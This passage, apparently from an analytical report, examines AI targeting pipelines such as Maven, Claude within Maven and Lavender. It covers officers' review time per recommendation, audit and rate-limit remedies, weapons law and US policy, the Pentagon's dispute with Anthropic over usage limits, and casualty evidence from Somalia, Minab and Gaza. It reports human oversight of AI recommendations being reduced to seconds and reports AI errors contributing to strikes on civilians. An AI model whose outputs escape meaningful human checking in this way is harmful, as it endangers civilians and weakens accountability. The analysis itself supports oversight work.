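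The battery crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire but almost none of the other conditions for control. They had seconds to decide, their battery was isolated, and they had no working signal from the aircraft. Scepticism alone would not have given them what they lacked, and the crew of USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake by acting against correct altitude data.

Both reviews recommended giving operators more control and better training, but training was slow to improve. The Army Research Laboratory reported that units preparing for new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006 completed their training events without meeting the performance objectives. Ten years after the shootings, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, still judged Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements.

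### Seventy-two seconds

The time an approver has for each recommendation depends on how many arrive and how many people share the review. If Maven generates 1,000 recommendations an hour and 20 people share the review, each person receives 50 and has 72 seconds for each. This calculation is illustrative, because the figures of 1,000 and 20 come from different settings.

The figure of 72 seconds per recommendation is an upper estimate, because it assumes that all 20 people do nothing else, take no breaks and never wait for a file to open. If two people must review each recommendation separately, each has 36 seconds. In 72 seconds an officer can look at a picture and read a summary, but usually can't send another drone to the site or reach the unit that last saw the vehicle.

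If a proper check took ten minutes (again an invented figure), 20 people could check 120 recommendations an hour, and checking all 1,000 would require 167 reviewers on duty. In a sworn declaration that Schogol cites, Stanley put the pace against Iran at 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about 21 an hour, which would give the same 20 people about 58 minutes for each target. The true figure depends on how many proposals officers see for every target struck, which the official counts do not include. Some Israeli officers have described reviews in Gaza that took only seconds, although others dispute this. The range from 72 seconds to 58 minutes suggests that time pressure is partly a choice, because a headquarters decides how many proposals to send forward and how many people will check them.

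### What better review would cost

The table compares four remedies for a headquarters that receives 1,000 recommendations an hour. It uses the invented ten-minute check and assumes that writing down a reason takes 30 seconds.

| Remedy | How it works | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling audit | A separate team examines a random 5 per cent of approvals | 8 or 9 auditors on duty | Often finds the mistake after the strike |
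| Forced independent check | A reviewer judges other evidence before seeing the system's label | 167 reviewers on duty | Fails if the other evidence shares the same source |
| Rate limit | The system forwards only as many proposals as staff can check | With 20 reviewers, 880 proposals an hour wait or lapse | The ranking program gains influence |
| Recorded reasons | The officer writes what supports the approval besides the system's score | 30 of the 72 seconds | Staff may paste in standard phrases |

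Forced independent checks address the most conditions because they provide both time and separate information. They also most closely resemble the West Point experiment, in which people answered before they saw the advice. An army could reserve them for the riskiest proposals, such as those near homes or based on a single sensor. When the target is a launcher about to fire, ten minutes may be too long, and the army's own soldiers may die because of the delay.

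A rate limit on proposals is easy to program but hard to keep, because commanders will want to raise it in the first days of a war, when proposals are most numerous. The limit also makes the ranking more important, since proposals that never reach an officer get no human review.

Audits and recorded reasons work better together. A written reason gives the auditor something to test, such as whether the second drone was there, and the prospect of an audit discourages officers from using standard phrases. But if software drafts the reason, the officer is back to approving the system's output. Oliverio reports that Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the same congressional hearing that policymakers should ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards. It can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system produced a recommendation.

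Another approach is to focus people's attention on cases where the AI's predictions are uncertain. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI's predictions were confident. The best policy automated the confident cases and sent the uncertain ones to people along with the AI's prediction. This policy would be a poor fit for targeting even if the rules allowed it, because double counting and outdated records produce high-confidence errors, which no person would review.

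Warnings about AI errors take little effort to give. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which telling people about AI errors reduced the influence of the AI's biases on their decisions. A warning can make an officer more willing to doubt a label, but that doubt is of limited use if the officer has 72 seconds and no other source of information.

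Davidovic would shift effort away from approval altogether wherever AI agents fuse the data. She thinks a ban is unrealistic and calls nominal sign-off "window-dressing" that distracts from other protections. Her alternatives include new test methods, safeguards that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. Such safeguards would partly address her worry about initiative, since ordinary software could block an order until an officer had consulted a named second source.

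None of these remedies helps if a refused target is proposed again. To prevent that, the army would have to attach each refusal to the target's track, send it to every system that holds a copy of the track, and require new evidence before anyone could propose the target again. This would have a drawback too, because an officer who wrongly rejected a real launcher would protect it across the whole network.

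## Which rules apply when most of the parts are not weapons?

Few rules require an officer's refusal to be binding on every system in a pipeline. The law of armed conflict governs attacks, whatever equipment the attacker uses. But rules on legal review, testing and senior approval mostly apply to weapons, and software that recognises, stores or ranks targets is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. It can therefore enter service with much less scrutiny than a missile, even though it determines which vehicles the approving officer sees.

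### What the law of armed conflict requires

The main rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the same duties as customary law.

Under the duty of distinction, attackers may direct force only at fighters and military objectives. If they doubt whether an object that normally serves civilians is helping the enemy, the Protocol requires them to presume that it isn't. The Protocol sets no permitted error rate, but an officer who knew that only 32 per cent of the hypothetical detector's detections were real launchers could hardly claim to have no doubt about a lorry it flagged.

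The duty of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. What is feasible depends on the time and equipment available, so a pipeline can raise the standard. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope software will check proposed targets against public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to review. Once that check takes a second, a commander has little excuse for skipping it. Urgency can also lower the standard, since a ten-minute check may not be feasible when a launcher is about to fire. Lack of time is a much weaker excuse if the officer has 72 seconds only because headquarters forwarded every proposal the software made.

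Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Commanders assess each attack separately, using the information reasonably available to them at the time. The law on attacks therefore applies to every strike but can fail to address an error repeated across them. For example, if software that estimates civilian harm missed one death in every ten strikes, its estimates would omit 1,300 deaths over 13,000 strikes, yet every commander might have acted lawfully on the figures provided.

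### Does a ranking program need a weapons review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state does not have to publish the result. The United States is not bound by the article but reviews weapons under its own policy.

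Lawyers disagree about whether the duty of legal review covers decision-support software. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, has argued that it should. The wording supports her view, because "means or method" must cover more than "weapon", and a program that changes how a force picks its targets looks like part of a method. The other side can point out that maps, binoculars and radios also shape attacks, and nobody sends them for legal review. They can also argue that such software injures no one by itself, and that the lawfulness of an attack depends on what people do with the output.

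A display is comparable to binoculars because the soldier using it still sees the lorry. The comparison fails for a recogniser if nobody looks at the lorry again after it has been labelled, because the label is then the only identification. A lawyer who reviews only the missile leaves out the part of the system that identified the target.

Even under the broad reading, a review is hard to carry out because reviewers need something definite to examine. Engineers may retrain a recogniser every few weeks, and a kill web may assemble a particular chain for the first time during an attack.

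### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must undergo realistic testing and a legal review, and the relevant staff must be able to audit their technologies and data sources. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The main exceptions are supervised defences against incoming attacks and certain non-lethal systems. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

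The directive explicitly excludes unarmed platforms, unguided munitions and any system that is not a weapon system. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that use autonomy to identify possible targets, alert an operator to them or rank them. Target-recognition software built into a missile launcher is therefore covered, but the same software may not be if it runs on a distant server.

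Which rules apply depends largely on where a weapon system ends. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as a combination of weapons with all the related equipment, people and services it needs to be self-sufficient. A reading that excludes Maven is easier to defend, because a battery that receives all its targets from Maven can also fire at coordinates someone reads out over a radio. A lawyer could still argue that the battery is not self-sufficient without Maven, which would make Maven part of the weapon system.

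The table applies these rules to the rocket-launcher example, with two possible weapons at the end. It also includes the Pentagon's six "responsible AI" tenets, which are broader principles from a 2021 memo. The law on attacks applies to the strike in every case.

| Component | Legal review of new weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Responsible-AI tenets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed drone with a camera | Unlikely | Excluded by name | Apply to any AI on board |
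| Recogniser on a server | Disputed | Outside, unless it counts as part of a weapon system | Apply |
| Fusion software and target database | Disputed | Outside, with the same exception | Apply to the AI functions |
| Ranking and pairing software | Disputed | Outside, with the same exception | Apply |
| Howitzer with unguided shells | Required when the gun or shell is new | Shells excluded | Do not apply |
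| Drone that searches for the launcher by itself | Required | Covered, normally with senior approval | Apply |

On the narrow reading, the directive may cover no component of a pipeline that ends in the howitzer. If the army replaces the howitzer with the searching drone, three senior officials must normally approve the drone. Before it is fielded, they must also verify that someone will monitor changes in its data inputs, which is the closest the directive comes to regulating the rest of the pipeline.

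The directive's central safety concept also fits pipelines poorly. The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If an officer mistakes the milk lorry for a launcher and approves a strike, the missile hits the object the officer selected. Investigators could still call the strike unintended, since nobody meant to attack a lorry, but it would count as a success in a test of the missile.

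Delays earlier in the pipeline can make a weapon's category uncertain. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, or whether that would amount to selecting new targets without an operator.

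The directive also applies only to the department. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations. Weapons and data can therefore come from an agency with different rules.

### American policy in 2026

The department's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 treats the pipeline as a whole more than the directive does, but it does so to speed up adoption. The strategy calls for AI agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", in a passage Davidovic quotes. It also orders officials to write permission for any lawful use into contracts for AI services.

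On 5 June President Trump signed a broader order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text remains the best available guide, though parts of it may be out of date.

The memorandum requires every AI technology that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to undergo rigorous testing. This covers the recogniser and the ranking program as well as the weapon. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. But it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Its accountability paragraph makes commanders answerable for obligations on free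 speech, surveillance and Americans' privacy, which matter little to a lorry driver abroad. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the memorandum of paying lip service even to constitutional rights and privacy.

The same memorandum rescinded its Biden-era predecessor and the associated guidance. A framework issued under that predecessor in October 2024 had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. It also barred them from circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a clear warning to readers. These were among the few American rules written for parts of a pipeline that are not weapons. A warning about AI output might have made officers more sceptical of the chatbot's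 claim about the Chinese ship's cargo.

Unpublished doctrine has moved in the opposite direction from the old framework. Targeting principles approved in April 2026 foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The principles state that AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but do not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

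The responsible-AI tenets cover decision support, but their formal status is weak. Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review published in October 2026, called them a memo and "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO surveyed officials on ten projects, including tools for finding targets and supporting tactical decisions. Officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and those on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample. But Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office responsible for the tenets had filled only three of its ten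 posts and that 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan were incomplete.

A counter-drone memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September sets different review requirements for weapons and other equipment. Lawyers should review counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, while equipment that is not a weapon, such as passive sensors, will not undergo extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials must also reuse another service's existing documents on a component or configuration when commanders face the same threat. This avoids duplicate work, but a component's old test results may not hold once it receives data from different sensors. Hegseth had issued a corrected copy by 10 November, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The memo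 does not change the rules for using these systems in operations.

Congress has mostly followed the same categories. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons. Those reports need not include a pipeline in which an officer approves each strike. For fiscal 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line and authority over operational testing. In October, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described the provision as one only the Senate committee had put forward. The provision would reorganise the forces that use autonomous systems, and could leave one command both operating and testing them.

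### A supplier's rules for one component

Anthropic supplied its language model, Claude, for classified Pentagon networks, including for operations against Iran, and tried to limit the model's use by contract. It objected to use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, which it thought the technology was not yet reliable enough to support. It wanted humans to make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose.

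In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is somewhat narrower, because it requires repeated conduct and does not expressly forbid a limit that the government has agreed to in a contract. In June, Bloomberg still described Anthropic as a supplier to the classified networks.

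The Pentagon was reasonably concerned that a company able to switch off the model handling every language task in Maven could stop much of the pipeline in wartime. But Anthropic's limit on weapons would have controlled less than people might assume from the dispute over it. The limit, like Directive 3000.09, focused on the end of the chain, so Claude could summarise the intelligence that led to a strike as long as a person gave the final approval. The Pentagon could also replace Claude with a model from a supplier that set no such condition.

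### The UN talks and REAIM

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts specific types of weapons. The UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding ban by 2026 on fully autonomous weapons. As of July 2026, the talks had not achieved their core goals, according to Just Security, partly because states disagreed about how to define such a weapon.

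The negotiators' draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. It does not cover a decision support system that sends proposals to an officer. Davidovic would extend the requirement to data fusion anyway, but her argument is stronger as a case for changing the draft than as an interpretation of it. She also notes growing agreement that people can exercise judgment before deployment, which would make it easier to meet the requirement without anyone examining the fused data.

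REAIM, a series of international conferences on responsible AI in the military domain, covers more than weapons. The strategic priorities document from its expert commission considers the whole life of an AI system, including those used for decision support, and warns of eroding human judgement in decisions about force. Its recommendations are not binding.

A binding agreement on decision support would also be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare verifying limits on AI with verifying the treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors distinguished the two by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can show what a neural network will do, and an inspector who saw a ranking program on a server would learn little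 about how officers used it.

### Are commanders' existing duties enough?

The first argument against new rules is that someone is already responsible for every attack. The April doctrine makes commanders responsible for priorities, effects, timing and obedience to the law of war, whatever automated tools they use. That responsibility still applies when engineers invent a new kind of software, and it avoids arguments over whether a database is part of a weapon. Extra reviews could also delay useful repairs, such as adding the database link that was missing before the Minab school strike, and people could die as a result.

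American weapons policy already treats a commander's duty to use weapons lawfully as insufficient. The Pentagon also requires others to test and review a missile before commanders use it, because a commander in the field can't discover a design fault. Nor can a commander discover that a target-recognition system's scores have shifted or that a database has gone out of date, and the same was true of the Patriot system's misclassifications in 2003.

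The stronger objection to pipeline rules is that they could cover too much, since almost anything can influence a target list and an oversight office with three staff cannot examine more than 300 AI projects in depth. A workable rule would have to start with the riskiest connections, such as those that carry an AI-generated identification into a fire order. For autonomous weapons, the Pentagon already requires monitoring of changes in data inputs and senior approval before fielding. It could extend both requirements to software that sends fire orders. It would also need to name one official who is responsible for the connected system, including the parts that other agencies and companies supply.

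## What do wartime records show about accuracy and civilian harm?

Militaries rarely publish how their targeting pipelines perform in war, so the public evidence comes mainly from casualty monitors, journalists and anonymous insiders. It includes one before-and-after comparison, reports on a few individual strikes and some leaked claims about error rates. In most of this evidence, the effect of the software can't be separated from the effect of the orders commanders received at the same time.

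### What would count as evidence

If AI halved the average number of civilian deaths per strike but let an army carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Both the supplier's claim of greater accuracy and a monitoring group's report of more civilian deaths could then be true. Even when software correctly identifies a militia commander, the bomb may still kill the family next door.

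To attribute harm to AI, researchers have to estimate how many civilians would have died without it. They need to know which strikes used AI and for what, because software that finds a truck has more effect on whether it is struck than software that formats the report afterwards. They also need to compare those strikes with similar ones that didn't use AI. If commanders use AI mostly against fleeting targets in towns, the strikes that used it will look worse even if the software reduces harm. Researchers need casualty counts compiled the same way for both groups. They must also allow for changes in the pace of strikes and the rules of engagement, because looser rules can raise the death toll without any new software.

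The comparison must also include many strikes. If 15 per cent of strikes harm civilians and AI would cut that to 10 per cent, researchers would need nearly 700 strikes with AI and as many without it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement. But Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in the war with Iran, which leaves hardly any strikes without Maven for comparison.

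### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Project Maven's image recognition arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. The Intercept and Airwars published the comparison on 18 November 2026. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of that article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the last row and last column, which are calculated by dividing those figures.

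| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | × 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | × 3.2 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | × 1.4 or more |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | × 1.3 |

Most of the rise in deaths reflects the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be partly chance. The fractions correspond to about 9 of 64 strikes and a little over 30 of 153. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap this wide would still occur roughly one time in four.

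The study uses a date as a proxy for AI use. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* reports that the software reached Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces, in December 2017, and the study puts every later strike in the "after" group. Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn*, the version published by Airwars, that the number of strikes Maven's algorithms assisted remains classified. If they assisted only a few of the 153 strikes, the averages would reveal almost nothing about the assisted ones.

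In the same year, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which ended the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the Pentagon moved approval away from the White House and let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes. Shabibi also mentions greater use of private contractors.

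The increase in strikes began before Maven arrived. Amnesty International counted 34 American strikes between Trump's designation in spring 2017 and the end of that year, more than in the previous five years combined. Amnesty and Airwars count strikes slightly differently, but their figures suggest that about half of the 64 "before" strikes took place under the new rules. Loosening the rules therefore can't fully explain the later rise either, unless commanders took time to make full use of the new rules. Maven and the course of the fighting may both have contributed.

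Later events in Somalia show how much the rules on strikes can matter. In early 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth removed the requirement for White House approval of strikes outside designated war zones. The United States then carried out 124 strikes in Somalia that year, nearly double the previous record of 63, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). A spokeswoman for US Africa Command linked the increase to the directive. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that an investigation of 884 air operations in four countries also tied civilian casualties to the rules on who may approve a strike and how much harm commanders may accept. The investigation used Airwars' data, however, so it isn't an independent check on the Somalia figures.

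### How reliable are the casualty counts?

Airwars compiles its counts from local and international news, social media, photographs, videos and official statements. It lists 103 incidents in Somalia that may have killed up to 170 civilians, while Africa Command has acknowledged six civilian deaths there, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, which relays figures from the Guardian. In one case, the military denied for a year that a strike at El Burr in April 2018 had killed civilians and then admitted it, according to a record in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*. That record gives a range of two to four dead, and the Somalia study counts the lower end of such ranges.

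A low count avoids overstating the total, but it may not allow a fair comparison over time. If more journalists and monitors were watching Somalia in 2019 than in 2016, they would have recorded a larger share of the deaths. It can also be unclear whether a strike was American. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023), an appendix published by UCLA's Promise Institute, counts 329 likely American strikes in Airwars' data. Africa Command had claimed 245 of them.

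Newer strikes will be harder to study. Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 and still wasn't providing them a year later, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

### What the Somalia study supports

Civilian harm rose in Somalia after AI came into use, but the study doesn't establish that AI caused the rise. The Intercept acknowledges this, calling it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. It also reports no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but this finding is limited because the data could not have revealed an improvement. If Maven had prevented 20 deaths while looser rules caused 60, the totals would still have risen.

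The accuracy of the first Maven models gives some reason for concern. Manson's book puts it below 30 per cent for detections in unfamiliar terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since Maven's developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. The danger from poor accuracy also depends on how much crews trust the software, since its errors make little difference if they learn to ignore it. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars, which suggests that crews there were supervised more loosely.

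Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but its published reply contains no casualty or error figures. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept's article contains no response from the Pentagon.

Data from Yemen could help separate the two causes. The Trump administration also loosened the rules for parts of that country in 2017. If Maven reached the forces there later than those in Somalia, researchers could compare the two campaigns during the gap, but they would need the deployment dates from the Pentagon.

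### Two strikes with a reported AI role

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in northern Syria. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

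Barisha is the most direct public link between an AI detection and civilian deaths, because the helicopters might never have fired if the software had also missed the vehicle. The software reportedly detected a real vehicle, and people judged it hostile, so a test of detection accuracy would count the event as a success. Maven's part became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

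In February 2024, American forces carried out 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria in one night. A military representative later said that Project Maven's algorithms had helped select targets. Among the dead was Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, according to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*. The military acknowledged that one of its strikes had probably killed him and sent his family a letter of condolence, but it said it could not determine whether that strike had used AI. If that is true, the military may not have a list of AI-assisted strikes, even a secret one.

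### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Counts of the dead differ. In April the local prosecutor put the final toll at 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Newsmax relayed an Iranian figure of 168 children, which is higher than the prosecutor's total for everyone killed.

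Admiral Cooper, the head of US Central Command, ordered an investigation and chose an Air Force general from outside his command to lead it. The investigators submitted their work in April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not released the report by mid-October, so its findings were public only through anonymous officials.

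Those officials describe a series of missed chances to prevent the strike. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American intelligence still classed it as a naval facility. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the targeting database, and nobody corrected the entry after later reviews of the building. The Pentagon's civilian-protection units, which had been cut, never examined the site. The administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault also left less time to finalise targets.

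The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the database as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry and whose replacement is years late. Target vetting, the procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, is optional. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command carried it out.

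American officials have said that they used Maven throughout the campaign, so its general use is established. AI's causal role at Minab is a reported finding from the anonymous officials, who list overreliance on AI among the contributing factors. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on a target, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying intelligence gaps. If both accounts are right, these staff were relying on a check that nobody had agreed to provide.

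It is not known whether an algorithm proposed the school as a target. The Decoder writes that Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but that doesn't show the school was among them. The false database entry was years old and could have misled a human planner just as easily. A campaign without AI might therefore have hit the school too, although planners working more slowly through a shorter list would have had more time to notice the football pitch.

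The day after the strike, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, was asked whether AI could have caused it. He answered in *Is AI already killing people by accident?* that he had no idea and probably never would. He added that nobody would know whether AI was helping or hurting until the military studied collateral damage empirically. Later leaks have made what happened at Minab much clearer, but his point about the need for empirical studies still holds.

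United Nations investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. That legal judgement doesn't depend on which software the planners used. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by then. According to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, Trump told reporters in June, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty." In July he said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

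In October, aides to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that the report on the Iran school strike would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although officials described it as nearly complete. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes a House bill provision that would give the Armed Services Committee the report within 30 days of its completion. The 30 days would not start while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still under way.

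The strike was also part of the background to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing in Washington on 16 September. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that a faster kill chain can make it hard to tell whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike. Oliverio reports that Joseph Chapa, the former officer, pointed out that a statistical system may give a very different output after a small change in its input. If an approval took a few seconds and the only record is a click, investigators can't tell what the officer considered, and rerunning the software later on slightly different data may not reproduce the recommendation.

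### Lavender's ten per cent and twenty seconds

The best-known figures for error and review time come from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender at one stage marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said that early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred people on its list and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

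One person working 40 hours a week would need about three years to complete 37,000 reviews at ten minutes each, but about five weeks at 20 seconds each. The officers' account is therefore plausible for an army that wanted many targets quickly, but that doesn't prove reviews were generally this short.

The 10 per cent error rate is more informative than most published figures because it is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked. Applied to the whole list of 37,000, it would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked, but nobody outside the army knows how many people on the list it attacked. The rate also applies only to the score needed to count someone as a militant when staff took the sample, and the officers said this threshold changed. Lowering it would add people with weaker evidence against them, so the error rate would probably have risen. The rate also depends on whom the checkers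 counted as affiliated with Hamas, and affiliation alone doesn't make someone a lawful target.

The error rate also does not count the people killed alongside a target. The officers said that in the first weeks their superiors accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant, and that the army often attacked these militants at home. By their account, a correct identification could lead to more civilian deaths than a mistaken one. Marcus considers the tolerance for civilian casualties a bigger problem in Gaza than the algorithms.

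The Israeli army denies using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It says the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and that analysts examine each target independently. Some of this is compatible with the officers' account, because a database can contain scores and an analyst's examination can be brief. The two accounts conflict over whether the examinations were independent and thorough. Testimony from six insiders with direct experience is serious evidence on that point, but they are a small group who chose to speak. The army could answer them with the sample check and records of review times.

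### The case that AI reduces harm

The improvements that CSIS describes in Maven and the detection rate that Ukraine's defence ministry claims both concern finding military objects. Better recognition could save civilians, but neither shows whether fewer civilians died. Newsmax reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war with Iran.

The stronger argument for AI is that it could catch mistakes people already make. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA who has studied civilian casualties for the US military, argues that software could detect civilians who enter a target area after planners have made their estimate, and protected sites missing from a no-strike list. The second kind of tool could have helped at Minab, where the painted walls and football pitch were visible from space. Software can continually compare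 new pictures with old ones to find such changes. But this argument is about what a well-designed system could do, and the site at Minab went unflagged even though an AI-enabled platform was in use.

An army also has to choose to use AI to reduce harm. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks that armies use targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes him as saying that leaders "have conflated speed/scale" with military victory. If an army uses the time it saves to carry out more strikes, any gain in accuracy per strike may not reduce total deaths. AI would be most likely to reduce harm if the army used some of that time to check each target again.

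### Which records would settle it?

Researchers could answer most of the open questions with records that armies either hold or could easily create.

| Record | What it would show | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| A log of each strike with the software's role and version | Which strikes used AI, and for which step | Classified; possibly missing for al-Qaim |
| Every proposal, including those that officers refused | The share of wrong proposals and how many of them people caught | Not public |
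| The time each reviewer spent and the sources they opened | Whether approvals involved independent checking | Not public; disputed for Lavender |
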